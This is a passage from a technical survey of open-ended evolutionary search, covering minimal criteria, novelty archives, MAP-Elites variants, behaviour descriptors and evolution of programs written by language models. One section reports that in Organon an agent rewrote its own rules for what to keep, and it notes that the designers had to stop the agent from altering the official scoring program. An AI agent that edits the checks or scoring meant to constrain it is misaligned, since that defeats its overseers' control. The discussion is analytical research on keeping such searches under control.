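Novelty search with a minimal criterion did much worse in mazes. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015), in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, ran it 30 times in each of six mazes and found it "generally ineffective". It did better than plain novelty search in two less deceptive mazes and worse in two highly deceptive ones.

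The likely explanation is that a fitness threshold brings back some of the deception that novelty search was meant to avoid. Once the threshold rises above the score of a robot on the true route, that robot can no longer reproduce, however new its position is. It could still reproduce under a fixed rule, such as staying inside the maze.

The charging task shows that a rising threshold can cope with some deception, but the mazes show that there is a limit to how much. To predict whether the threshold will help, a designer would need to know how misleading the fitness function is, and a designer who knew that might find it easier to write a better function instead.

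### Criteria that depend on another population

A criterion can also depend on what other candidates can do. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolved mazes and maze-running robots together without measuring novelty. A robot may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one robot solves it. This rule does not reward harder mazes, yet the mazes and the robots' solutions became more complex over time.

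The rule excludes mazes that no robot can solve, and nobody has to define a suitable level of difficulty. The set of solvable mazes also changes as the robots change. POET, which builds on this work, generates obstacle courses for walking robots and accepts only those that are neither too easy nor too hard.

*Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (Dharna, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens when a system like POET loses its minimal criterion. The paper's system, PINSKY, creates levels for a simple dungeon game and pairs each level with a neural network that learns to play it. The player has to collect a key and take it to a door while monsters chase it. From time to time, the program tries every network on every level and replaces a level's current network if another does better.

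A new level is too easy if a player that moves at random can win it, and too hard if a standard planning program with 40 milliseconds per move cannot. The upper limit on difficulty matters more here than for walking robots, since a small change can make a game level impossible to finish.

In two runs of the basic game with the criterion, the networks solved 90 and 83 per cent of the levels. In one run without it, they solved 61 per cent. In a harder version with several doors, they solved 29 per cent with the criterion and 10 per cent without it, in one run each. Without the criterion, the levels also became more alike. When Dharna and colleagues grouped them by six features, including the number of monsters and the distance to the nearest key, a single group dominated.

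The fall in solved levels is hard to interpret. With the criterion, the networks faced only levels that the planning program had won. Without it, some levels may have been impossible, which would lower the percentage solved even if the networks played just as well. The loss of variety doesn't have this problem, but the evidence for it comes from only two runs, and one group of levels often dominated even with the criterion.

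Dharna and colleagues argue that variety matters because a network trained on one kind of level can prove useful on another. The runs with several doors fit this explanation: 47 per cent of solved levels had received a player from a different group with the criterion, and 31 per cent without it. In the basic game, though, the share was 41 per cent without the criterion and 39 and 41 per cent in the two runs with it. Less movement between groups therefore doesn't explain why the networks solved fewer levels in that game.

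Removing the criterion made levels less varied in PINSKY, but it made bodies more varied in Chromaria. One possible reason is that PINSKY's mutations are slightly more likely to add objects than to remove them. If nothing stops this, levels may all drift toward the same crowded state, whereas Chromaria's colours can drift in any direction. Whatever the cause, a designer can't assume that a minimal criterion will affect variety in one system as it did in another.

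A minimal criterion also inherits the weaknesses of the method used to check it. PINSKY would discard a level as too hard if the planning program could not win it in the time allowed, even if a person could.

### Filters on language models and their tasks

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. Its system, AC/DC, evolves a population of models together with the tasks that test them. It makes a new model by merging the weights of two existing ones, and may then make small random changes to the result. A larger language model writes the tasks, each with an answer and a small program that scores attempts. Both the models and the tasks have to meet a minimal criterion. Some systems of self-modifying agents use a comparable entry test.

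Merging two models can produce one that outputs nonsense. To catch such models, AC/DC takes each new model's answers to three random tasks and has another language model judge whether the text is coherent. This gibberish filter runs after the new models have attempted the tasks and before the program decides which to keep. Models that fail can't become parents. Models that pass compete on how many tasks they solve and on how much their successes differ from those of better models.

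The filter on tasks works similarly to the rule for mazes. If none of the models can solve a new task, the program removes it and restores the task it came from. Earlier steps check that the task is new and that its scoring program runs.

Dai and colleagues measured coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a small group answers correctly. In a comparison with earlier methods, AC/DC reached 60.82 per cent with three models and 69.00 per cent with eight. Removing the gibberish filter lowered coverage by 2.46 percentage points with three models and 1.18 points with eight. Replacing the method that selects for quality and diversity lowered coverage by 2.39 and 0.88 points.

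A simple pass-or-fail check seems to matter about as much as a far more elaborate selection method, but the exact sizes of these effects are doubtful. Removing all the evolutionary components at once lowered the score by only 2.36 points with three models, slightly less than removing the check alone, but by 7.02 points with eight models.

Three answers are enough to catch a badly broken model but not one that fails occasionally. Suppose a model produces gibberish on one task in five, the judge never makes a mistake, and one incoherent answer is enough for rejection. The model still passes with probability 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. A model that produces gibberish on nine tasks in ten passes only 0.1 per cent of the time. The filter would need 21 answers to reduce the first model's chance of passing to below 1 per cent. A minimal criterion can bring a designer close to controlling what reproduces,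 if the fault is easy to recognise and the program takes enough samples.

The task filter can't distinguish a faulty task from a fair one that is too hard for the current models, so it removes both. It may therefore discard a task that would have been ideal for later models. In a separate check, three reviewers judged 97.8 per cent of a sample of 47 generated tasks to be correct. The earlier tests for errors probably contributed to this result.

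During evolution, AC/DC also limited answers to 512 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. No score rewarded brevity, but a model that ran out of space was less likely to finish a task. Dai and colleagues observed that the evolved models seemed to give shorter answers than the comparison models, which helped on benchmarks that cut answers off at 1,024 tokens. They list choosing the right minimal criteria among the remaining challenges, a difficulty similar to one Lehman and Stanley had warned about in 2010.

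### Adjusting the criterion to keep a population alive

In Genesis, the system that Sharma ran without a fitness function, a regulator adjusts the criterion to keep the share of viable organisms within a chosen range. The Chromaria runs instead kept the required match fixed, and the share of successful creatures rose. To hold that share steady, a regulator would have had to keep making the criterion harder.

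One of the constraints in Genesis is that organisms with longer genomes need more energy. The part that depends on genome length L is 0.005 · L^1.5, so a genome of length 100 requires 5 units and one of length 400 requires 40. An organism can carry a longer genome only if it can supply this disproportionate increase in energy.

Sharma counted 7 of the 12 runs as active. In those runs, a median of at least a tenth of the changes to genomes lasted more than 500 generations. Genesis did significantly better than four alternatives, one of which kept the constraints fixed. This suggests that adjusting a criterion can help keep a search going.

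Genesis is a short, small study by a single author, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the minimal criterion. After physical limits remove some organisms, the program selects survivors by comparing the rest on energy efficiency, resource gathering and the stability of their interactions. It doesn't rank organisms by a single number, but an organism that is better on all three measures has an advantage. The system therefore selects for performance more than a pure pass-or-fail rule would.

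Complexity in the active runs reached a maximum of between 140 and 155 on Sharma's measure, which is based on how far a description of an organism can be compressed. The regulator could keep evolution active without making it produce more complex organisms.

Sharma then tested whether complexity would grow if the organisms could change their surroundings. In ten runs of 50,000 generations, they could release a long-lasting chemical. In ten others, they used the energy needed for a release but released nothing. The chemical built up as intended in the first group, but the complexity of the organisms' actions was the same in both groups, at 0.068 on a different scale from the earlier measure.

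Sharma suspects that fixed physical rules may limit complexity, and plans an experiment with 100 worlds whose rules can evolve. Worlds would reproduce in proportion to how much complexity they sustain, which would reintroduce a score, applied to whole worlds.

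## Experiments with what the archive keeps and discards

In Genesis, the program put old genotypes from the archive back into the population when novelty ran low. In the original maze experiments, the program used archived robots only to score the novelty of new ones, never as parents. Discarding an archive entry can therefore remove a potential parent or only a point of comparison, depending on how the program uses the archive.

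### Scoring novelty and supplying parents

Suppose a robot's behaviour is a single number, the point where it stops along a corridor, and its novelty score is the average distance to its k = 2 nearest neighbours. The current population stops at 4, 5 and 6, and earlier robots stopped at 1 and 2. Without an archive, a new candidate at 1.5 is compared only with the current population. Its distances are 2.5 and 3.5, so it scores 3.0. A candidate at 8 has distances of 2 and 3, so it scores 2.5. The search therefore favours the candidate at 1.5 and returns to a part of the corridor that earlier robots had already reached.

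If the archive holds the robots at 1 and 2, the candidate at 1.5 is only 0.5 from each of them and scores 0.5. The candidate at 8 still scores 2.5, so the search favours it. Dropping the entry at 2 would raise the score of the candidate at 1.5 to 1.5, and dropping both entries would return it to 3.0. Dropping entries makes an old behaviour count as new again, but it doesn't remove any parents, because the archive wasn't supplying any.

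An archive that supplies parents has to store each candidate's genome as well as its behaviour. After discarding an entry, the search can no longer build on that candidate, although it can still build on the candidate's offspring.

*Selection-Expansion* (Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) compared novelty search with goal exploration. Goal exploration archives every candidate it tries. To produce a new one, it picks a random target behaviour, finds the archived candidate that came closest to it, and mutates that candidate. In the paper's version of novelty search, about 10 per cent of each generation's offspring enter the archive, which is used only to score novelty. Parents come from a fixed-size population of the most novel candidates among the previous population and its offspring. A candidate that drops out of this population never reproduces again, even if the archive still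 contains it.

Which method explored faster depended on the task. In one task, a simulated arm threw a projectile. A small change to its controller moved the landing point only slightly. Goal exploration soon reached the limits of the arm's range, while novelty search spent many generations filling in the centre. In a maze, novelty search reached every region after about 2,500 generations, while goal exploration had by then reached only 90 per cent.

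The difference between goal exploration and novelty search in the maze came from what each method discarded. A small change to a robot that had got far into the maze often produced one that ran into the first wall. Goal exploration kept these blocked robots and continued to choose them as parents, whereas novelty search dropped them and concentrated on the robots that had got furthest. Discarding candidates can therefore speed up exploration, but a designer needs some idea of how often good parents have useless offspring to know whether it will.

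### Admitting the most novel, a random sample or nothing

In the original novelty search, a moving novelty threshold keeps the archive growing at a fairly steady rate. The designer can set that rate but doesn't choose what goes into the archive.

Gomes and colleagues also compared ways of filling the archive in their six-maze study, in which they found rising fitness thresholds ineffective. One version replaced the moving threshold with a simpler rule, adding the six most novel candidates of each generation. Another added six candidates at random, and a third used no archive, so novelty depended only on the current population of 200. The researchers tried each version with six values of k between 1 and 199.

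The mazes differed in how much of the space a robot could ignore on its way to the goal. This was about 30 per cent in the maze called Hard, about 85 per cent in Subset, which also had narrow corridors, and 99.5 per cent in Open, which had no outer boundary. Each combination of archive and k had 30 runs in each maze, or 180 in total.

Gomes and colleagues measured how often a run produced a robot that reached the goal, and how evenly the search explored. To measure evenness, they divided the reachable space into 100 equal regions and compared the share of robots that ended in each region with a perfectly even distribution. A score of 1 means every region received the same share. Across all settings, average success rates ranged from roughly 30 to 70 per cent, and evenness from roughly 0.35 to 0.65.

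The random archive did best on both measures. It produced more even exploration than the novelty-based archive at every value of k (p < 0.001) and was less sensitive to the choice of k. Its success rate was at or near its best for any k from 5 to 100, compared with 15 to 100 for the novelty-based archive and 5 to 15 without an archive.

One argument for random admission, made before this study, is that an archive of only highly novel candidates penalises new areas that deserve more attention. The first robot to get through a narrow gap is very novel, so it enters the archive at once and lowers the score of the next robot that does so. A random sample mostly contains behaviours the search has already produced many times, so it lowers the scores of well-explored areas first.

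Without an archive, the success rate at k = 5 was not significantly different from the best result with a novelty-based archive (p = 0.91) or a random one (p = 0.09). The methods may still differ, since 180 runs of each could easily miss a difference of several percentage points. With k = 199, which compares each robot with the whole population, having no archive gave the worst results of all.

How fast the archive grew made no significant difference to the success rate, whether the program added 2 or 14 candidates per generation. Choosing between random and novelty-based admission is therefore a fairly dependable way to make exploration more even, at least in mazes of this kind, though neither rule lets the designer choose which region to explore.

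### Limiting the size of the archive

These archives had no size limit. In a long run, comparing every new candidate with a growing archive becomes slow, so designers often cap the archive's size and remove old entries.

Suppose the corridor ends at 12, the population has moved to 10, 11 and 12, and the archive holds entries at 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9. With a cap of four, the archive must drop one. Dropping the oldest, at 1, raises the novelty of a candidate at 1.5 from 0.5 to 3.0. Dropping the most crowded, at 8, leaves that score at 0.5 and raises the score of a candidate at 8 only from 0.5 to 1.0. Removing the oldest entries therefore makes regions that the search left long ago score as novel again, while removing crowded ones leaves no large gaps in the record.

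*BR-NS* measured what happens when the cap is too low. It used a simulated four-legged robot in a large maze and described each behaviour by 16 positions along the robot's path. The archive gained 10 entries per generation, so archives capped at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 entries would fill after 200, 400 and 600 generations. The researchers recalculated the novelty of robots from an early generation as the search went on. If the archive worked perfectly, their novelty would keep falling. With all three caps, it fell at first and then rose again, in one case above its starting value. Larger archives seemed less affected, though each size had only three runs.

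The paper's alternative replaces the archive with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to match the first one's output for every behaviour the search has produced. If their outputs differ for a behaviour, the search probably hasn't produced it before, so the size of the difference is the novelty score. Old behaviours regained high novelty scores less often with this method. However, a trained network has no separate entry for each behaviour, which makes it hard for a designer to protect or remove a single record.

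Researchers usually explain the archive as a way to keep the search from cycling through the same places, as Lehman and Stanley did in 2011. Salehi and colleagues call this explanation inaccurate, or at least incomplete, because a large archive can also send the search back to places it has visited. In the corridor with all five entries, a candidate at 11.5 scores 0.5, while one at 4.5, between the entries at 2 and 7, scores 2.5, so the search goes back to fill that gap. Going back can be useful because reaching somewhere new may depend on a rare mutation that takes many attempts from the same place.

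They demonstrated the effect with behaviours that lie along a spiral. The novelty score measured straight-line distance, so points on neighbouring coils counted as close even if they were far apart along the spiral. Mutations also tended to carry candidates outward. Without an archive, the population got stuck near the outer edge. With an unlimited archive, it moved outward until records accumulated there, then back toward the centre, and kept swinging between the two until it had covered the whole spiral.

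Archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries were too small to send the population all the way back. Consistent success required more than 1,000 entries, even though the population had only 30 members. These archives discarded entries at random, so the experiment doesn't show whether a smaller archive would have been enough if the most crowded entries had been removed instead. The spiral is also simple by design, with only one route between any two points.

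The two studies can be reconciled. Going back is useful when the archive has a good record of everywhere else, but wasteful when the search goes back only because the program has deleted the record. Choosing a safe cap on the archive's size still requires some idea of how large the space of behaviours is, which is often unknown in an open-ended search.

### Keeping the best candidate in each niche

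Quality-diversity search usually draws its parents from the archive. In its best-known form, MAP-Elites, the designer divides the possible behaviours into a grid of cells. The program picks an occupied cell at random, mutates the candidate in it, and finds the cell where the offspring belongs. It stores the offspring there if the cell is empty or if the offspring scores higher than the current occupant, which the program then discards.

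This rule never replaces a cell's candidate with a worse one, but it can make a search leave a promising cell too soon. The problem arises in CMA-ME, a variant that moves toward the candidates that most improve the archive. If it finds five candidates in a row that each score 100 in a cell that started at 0, the improvements are 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0. After the first candidate, nothing keeps the search in that cell, even if a little more searching there would have found a better one.

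Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, replaced the holder's score with a threshold that rises gradually. Their method, CMA-MAE, gives every cell a threshold t. A candidate with score f enters if f is greater than t, and the program then updates the threshold:

t ← (1 − α) · t + α · f

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the same five candidates raise the threshold to 50, 75, 87.5 and so on. Their improvements shrink from 100 to 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so the search stays in the same area for a while and then leaves.

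As a side effect, a worse candidate can replace a better one. If a candidate scoring 100 raises the threshold from 0 to 50, a later candidate scoring 60 can replace the first. *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) therefore warns that programs using the method have to store the best candidates separately.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis varied α and measured coverage, the share of cells that the search filled in 10,000 iterations.

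| Learning rate α | Coverage, mathematical test problem | Coverage, robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.06% | 66.25% |
| 0.001 | 79.36% | 79.07% |
| 0.01 | 83.31% | 79.24% |
| 0.1 | 76.19% | 78.85% |
| 1 | 43.50% | 76.01% |

At α = 0, the threshold never rises and the search behaves like an ordinary optimizer that heads for a single peak. At α = 1, the method is nearly the same as CMA-ME. Values in between worked well, even when α changed by a factor of 100, so a designer can get wide coverage without tuning α carefully. But the gain depends on the problem, and it was small for the robot arm, where no method could have covered more than 80.24 per cent of the cells.

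The gradual threshold also helps when every candidate scores the same. Under the strict rule, a filled cell can then never change again. In CMA-MAE, each visit raises the cell's threshold slightly, which makes the next visit less rewarding. The thresholds therefore serve the purpose of a novelty archive by steering the search toward cells it has visited less often. Fontaine and Nikolaidis proved that the search then behaves as if it were moving downhill on a count of past visits.

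### Competing without a grid

A grid wastes space if many of its cells are impossible to fill. For example, obstacles may keep a robot out of part of a room, and the cells for that part stay empty however long the search runs. Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, removed the grid and kept a fixed number of candidates according to how far each one is from those that outperform it. The program does the following for each candidate:

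1. It finds all the candidates with higher fitness.
2. It measures how much their behaviour differs from this candidate's.
3. It averages the distances to the k nearest of them and uses the result as the candidate's score.

The fittest candidate has no fitter candidate to be compared with, so it receives an infinite score and always stays. Suppose k = 2 and two strong candidates sit at 4 and 7 on a line. A mediocre candidate at 3 scores (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. An even weaker one at 10 scores (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5, so it is more likely to survive, because it behaves less like the strong candidates.

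Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues ran each method 10 times per task and measured coverage and the total fitness of the candidates in different niches. Their method beat MAP-Elites with a two-legged walker and with a four-legged robot among obstacles. Without the obstacles, the two methods did about equally well, which supports the idea that unreachable cells had been the problem. In mazes where the behaviour included up to 30 points along the robot's path, their method beat MAP-Elites in every version, but its lead over the other two methods tested was not statistically significant with 2 or 10 points.

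Dominated novelty search finds a better collection than MAP-Elites, but removing the grid gives the designer fewer fixed places to intervene. In MAP-Elites, the designer can inspect the candidate in any cell and close the cell if necessary. In dominated novelty search, a candidate's place depends on which others are present, so it can lose that place when a fitter one appears nearby.

### Archives of programs written by language models

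In many recent systems, the candidates are computer programs, and a language model writes new versions of them. Most optimize a fixed score, so they are not strictly open-ended, but they must also choose what to keep. *RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for document-retrieval algorithms, keeps programs in several separate grids based on code length and difference from other programs. A new program replaces the one in its cell only if it scores higher. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) uses the same replacement rule and favours recent, high-scoring programs as parents. In its largest run, about 12 per cent of the language model's outputs entered the archive. By contrast, *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) keeps every program that runs properly, whatever its score, to preserve variety.

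These archives often have a third use as a source of examples, which lets a program influence later ones without being their parent. In *EvoX* (2026), the language model may receive past programs as inspiration along with the parent it has to modify. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), several language-model agents work on separate populations, and each can read any archived program from any population.

*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) tested how the choice of parent programs affects results on the problem of packing circles into a limited space. Choosing parents by their fitness and number of offspring worked better than building only on the best program so far. Starting from the original program every time worked worst, but that version also gave the language model no feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from ignoring the archive.

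Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, let an agent rewrite its own search rules during a run, including the rule for what to keep. The initial rule kept the highest-scoring programs. Across 21 runs, each on a different task, the agent replaced that rule in 10. Depending on the task, the new rules reserved places for programs with different ancestors, for short programs, or for recent failures that might be repairable.

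Two of the runs show that a rule based only on current scores can discard useful candidates. In a database task, the search had long since discarded the only candidate with the best result on one dataset. That candidate had been a parent just once, yet all the leading programs in the run descended from its offspring. The agent responded by using discarded top performers as parents again. In another task, scores varied so much that a program with a recorded cost of 1.16 million scored between 1.64 and 1.71 million when the agent retested it. After the agent began averaging repeated tests, it brought back some discarded candidates, and the best final program descended from one of them.

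These are case reports rather than controlled comparisons. The agent changed many other rules in the same runs, so nobody can tell how much the new retention rules contributed. The reports do show that a low score is a poor guide to a candidate's value as a parent. They also show a problem for control, because in both Organon and EvoX the search can rewrite the rule for what to keep to get better results. A designer who relies on that rule to keep something out would have to prevent the agent from changing it, as Ahmed and colleagues did with the official scoring program.

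### Deleting a dangerous candidate

If a designer deletes an archived candidate because it is dangerous, the search can no longer use it as a parent, but the deletion may also make the search more likely to find it again.

In the corridor with the population at 4, 5 and 6 and archive entries at 1 and 2, suppose stopping at 2 turns out to be dangerous. A new robot that stops there scores only 0.5, because the archive already contains that behaviour. If the designer deletes the entry at 2, the score rises to 1.5, which increases the reward for repeating the dangerous behaviour. Deleting the entry at 1 as well, as a precaution, raises the score to 2.5, the same as for a robot that explores new ground at 8.

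Grids have a similar problem. If a cell in MAP-Elites is emptied, the next candidate to land there gets in, however poor it is. CMA-ME ranks candidates that fill an empty cell above any that improve an occupied one, so emptying a cell would draw the search back to it.

A safer method is to delete a dangerous candidate's genome, so that nobody can run or copy it, but keep the description of its behaviour, so that the novelty score still counts that behaviour as old. In a grid, the designer can mark the cell as closed. Keeping this record removes the extra incentive to return to the behaviour but, like a minimal criterion, can't stop the search from trying it again. The record also penalises harmless behaviours that look similar, and it doesn't penalise dangerous ones that differ in the features the designer chose to measure.

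Descendants are harder to deal with. They may have inherited whatever made the candidate dangerous, and deleting their ancestor doesn't affect them. A designer with a complete family tree could delete them all, but this may throw away much of the search's progress. In Organon's database task, removing every descendant of that one discarded parent would have eliminated all the leading programs. Where language models read each other's work, even a complete family tree would miss some of the influence. Each agent in AgenticEvolve has one continuous conversation throughout the search, so a program it has read may remain there after the archive has dropped it.

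Experiments with digital organisms suggest that a lost ability can return even when no organism with it survives. *Exploring Mass Extinction and Recovery in Communities of Digital Organisms* (Yedid, 2007) used Avida, a system in which small self-copying programs compete for resources. Some communities evolved a complex logical function called EQU. Yedid then sharply cut the supply of resources, causing a mass extinction and the loss of EQU. After the supply recovered, EQU often evolved again, in many cases in lineages that had never had it.

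Yedid also started new populations from survivors that descended from organisms with EQU but could no longer perform it themselves. These populations were quite likely to regain it, even when their founders came from a community that had not done so the first time. They often reused a substantial part of the old genetic mechanism, though the amount varied widely. Deleting every organism that performed EQU would therefore have left much of the machinery for it in descendants that had lost the function. The rate of return would differ in another system, because Yedid attributes the outcome to both chance and adaptive pressure, and the extinction was caused by scarcity rather than by a designer's targeted deletion.

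## Experiments with the descriptors that define difference

The descriptor determines which differences the search can detect. The original maze experiments compared robots only by where they stopped. If Lehman and Stanley had recorded the route as well, the same algorithm would also have rewarded new routes to places that earlier robots had already reached.

### How MAP-Elites uses a descriptor

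The effect of descriptors is easiest to see in MAP-Elites, which uses them to form a grid. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the algorithm in detail, and *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) still calls it the canonical quality-diversity method. Suppose a designer wants fast robots of many shapes. The designer chooses speed as the score and height and weight as the descriptors, then divides each descriptor into ranges. Each combination of ranges is a cell in the grid. The program generates some random robots, measures them, and puts each one in the matching cell, keeping only the fastest in each. It then repeatedly makes mutated copies of the stored robots. Each copy goes to the cell that matches its own height and weight, which may not be its parent's cell, and replaces any slower robot there.

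The designer can't request a robot for a particular cell, because the program can only change a genome and then measure which cell the resulting robot belongs in. A cell may stay empty because no robot could have that height and weight, or because the search never found one, and the grid looks the same in both cases.

Mouret and Clune tried the method on simulated soft robots made of up to 1,000 small cubes of muscle, soft tissue or a stiff material like bone. Earlier evolutionary searches had rarely produced robots with bone, although the researchers had tried many settings and environments to encourage it. Rewarding bone in the fitness function might have produced too much of it. Mouret and Clune instead used the percentage of bone and the percentage of space filled as the two axes of a grid of 128 by 128 cells.

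MAP-Elites filled significantly more of this grid than either a search for speed alone or one that also rewarded diversity (p < 0.002). Its fastest robots were about as fast as those from the other two searches. In one part of the grid, the robots changed gradually from quick, two-legged, rabbit-like forms to slow, turtle-like ones with heavy shells. The data are preliminary, with five to eight finished runs per method.

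On the first of the four questions, moving this lever clearly does shift results in a predictable direction, but only for the features that the designer names. The robots varied smoothly in bone and size in every run, while the underlying body designs differed from run to run. What happens to an unmeasured feature depends on the score, the mutations and chance. If the descriptor leaves out the number of legs, each cell keeps its fastest robot however many legs it has, and a grid full of two-legged robots counts as complete.

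A fixed grid also limits how far the search can go. Mouret and Clune acknowledge that, by definition, MAP-Elites cannot be open-ended, because it never adds new kinds of cell to the original grid. For example, if the grid were based on height and weight and a robot evolved flight, the program would still classify the robot only by height and weight.

### The cost of a longer description

Measuring more features multiplies the number of cells, which limits its use as a remedy. Two features with 10 ranges each give 100 cells, and six give a million. A budget of 100,000 evaluations allows an average of 1,000 per cell in the small grid, but would leave at least 90 per cent of the large one empty. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) calculates that 50 features with only two ranges each would need 1.13 × 10¹⁵ cells, and that the empty grid would take up 4 petabytes of memory.

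In *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites Algorithm*, Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) measured the effect in a maze. They described each robot by its position at one, five or ten moments, with two coordinates per position. They ran each version 30 times, with 200,000 evaluations per run. The last column below is the number of cells multiplied by the median share filled.

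| Positions recorded | Cells in the grid | Share filled | Cells filled, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,041 | 72% | 3,600 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 9% | 5,300 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.5% | 5,200 |

Going from five positions to ten made the grid almost 18 times as large, but the search stored about the same number of robots.

The sparse grid did little harm in the maze, where the best robots still reached the goal. It did much more harm to a simulated six-legged walker. The best robot in a typical run walked at 0.47 metres per second with 6 features, 0.21 with 12 and 0.16 with 24. Vassiliades and colleagues explain that MAP-Elites picks parents at random from all the robots it has stored, so a huge grid full of mediocre robots weakens the pressure to improve.

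Their remedy is to fix the number of cells by spreading a chosen number of points evenly through the space of features and assigning each candidate to the nearest point. With 10,000 cells, the walker reached 0.47, 0.45 and 0.44 metres per second with the same three descriptors. The descriptors differed in kind as well as length: the shortest recorded how long each foot touched the ground, and the others listed settings of the controller. But the speeds barely fell when the number of cells stayed fixed, so the size of the grid was probably the main cause of the earlier slowdown.

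A long description still has a drawback when the number of cells is fixed, because each cell has to cover a wider range of behaviours. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) describes the same trade-off: too many cells reduce quality and too few reduce diversity. In *AutoQD* (2025), a method that finds descriptors automatically, the average quality of the stored solutions also fell as the descriptor grew. The paper suggests this is because good combinations become rarer as features are added. If only half the range of each feature allows good performance, a quarter of the combinations are good with two features, but only about 1.6 per cent with six.

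### Choosing which differences to ignore

A short descriptor helps only if it leaves out the right information. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) tested this by changing the descriptor and keeping the rest of the algorithm fixed, with 70 runs per version. In its artificial task, a candidate consists of four points on a 100 by 100 grid. All four start at (0, 0), and the candidate succeeds when the first point reaches the opposite corner, at (99, 99). The other three points have no effect on success.

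When the descriptor included all four points, 29 of the 70 runs failed to find a solution within 2 million evaluations. With three points, 21 failed. With only the point that mattered, the search needed an average of 63,440 evaluations.

Kistemaker and Whiteson then shortened the description further by treating pairs of positions as the same. For example, a point at (10, 20) has the same prospects of reaching the far corner as one at (20, 10). Merging these pairs folds the grid along the diagonal from start to goal, and it reduced the average to 27,427 evaluations. Folding along the other diagonal gave a descriptor of the same size but merged the start with the goal. Candidates that had nearly reached the goal then had the same description as ones that had hardly moved, and only 6 of the 70 runs succeeded.

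Kistemaker and Whiteson concluded that a descriptor should treat candidates as alike if their descendants have similar chances of success, and as different otherwise. It is hard to tell which candidates those are. In three mazes, they compared a descriptor that recorded only the robot's end point with one that recorded eight positions along its path. The end point worked better in Lehman and Stanley's medium maze, and the two did not differ significantly in the hard one. In a new star-shaped maze, the end point did substantially worse, which they had not expected. They suspect that many robots got stuck in the same narrow corridors, and that the end point did not record useful differences in how they had got there.

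Finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the original problem, and choosing descriptors arbitrarily doesn't avoid the difficulty. *Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2025) reports that its learned search method did about as well as a plain genetic algorithm on robot control tasks when the descriptors were random, and significantly better when they suited the task.

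### When variety leads away from quality

Designers often want variety in features that have little to do with success. *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and colleagues, 2015) showed that performance depends on how well a descriptor aligns with quality, meaning how much finding something new also tends to lead to something better. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) reported a larger experiment in harder mazes.

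The experiments compared two descriptors of a robot's run through a maze. The first, the robot's end point, is closely aligned with success because a search that keeps finding new end points will eventually find the goal. The second recorded which way the robot mostly faced (north, east, south or west) in each fifth of its run. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 patterns, and a search could produce all of them without solving the maze.

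The aim was to collect a good robot for each of the 1,024 patterns of direction. A robot that reached the goal earned 1,000 points for its pattern, so a perfect collection would score 1,024,000. The researchers tested 15 combinations of algorithm and descriptor in three mazes, running each combination 20 times per maze, for a total of 900 runs.

In the easiest maze, several searches using the direction descriptor came close to a perfect score. But three of the 20 MAP-Elites runs with that descriptor scored only about 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, even though they had filled every cell. Many of their robots had found a new pattern of turns while driving around inside a dead end, so a full grid was good evidence only of variety in direction.

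In the two harder mazes, every search that used only the direction descriptor made less progress toward the goal than a plain fitness-based search (p < 0.05), while those that used the end point made more (p < 0.001). In the hardest maze, only one direction-based method reached the goal, finding two solutions in 20 runs. The end-point searches even produced higher-scoring collections of direction patterns, although they didn't search for such patterns. The score adds up quality across patterns, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more patterns.

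A designer who wants one kind of variety may therefore do better by rewarding another. Rewarding new end points and new directions separately worked best overall and was among the best methods in all three mazes. The statistical tests don't correct for the many comparisons, but the reversal between the easy and hard mazes is large enough to take seriously.

Pugh, Soros and Stanley suggest testing whether a descriptor is aligned by running novelty search with that descriptor alone and checking whether it beats a fitness-based search. This test is useful when somebody can score success, but less useful in a search for things that nobody has thought of yet.

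### Descriptors learned from data

A program can also learn the descriptor from data. Grillotti and Cully (2021) tested one such program, AURORA, on three simulated robot tasks in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*. AURORA starts from raw sensor data, such as camera pictures or the full path of an object. A second program, the encoder, compresses each recording into a few numbers, which serve as the descriptor. After the search has collected new behaviours for a while, the encoder retrains on everything in the archive, and AURORA recalculates every stored descriptor. The gaps between updates grow over time, with updates at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100 and 150, for example.

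AURORA performed about as well as methods with hand-written descriptors, and it found behaviours that were new in more ways. If a designer measures only where a pushed object ends up, the search does not reward different ways of pushing it there. An encoder trained on the whole path can detect those differences.

With learned descriptors, the designer no longer has to choose the features but can't name them either. Grillotti and Cully note that the learned descriptors are likely to be laid out differently in two runs of the same experiment, and they also shift with each update. An instruction such as "more robots in this region" may therefore mean something else after retraining. The fourth question is whether a lever still works as the search goes on. A learned descriptor can adapt to behaviours that a fixed grid would overlook, but adapting changes what its measurements mean. *Neuroevolution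 is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) describes a partial compromise called RUDA, which biases AURORA's descriptor toward behaviours that help with a chosen task.

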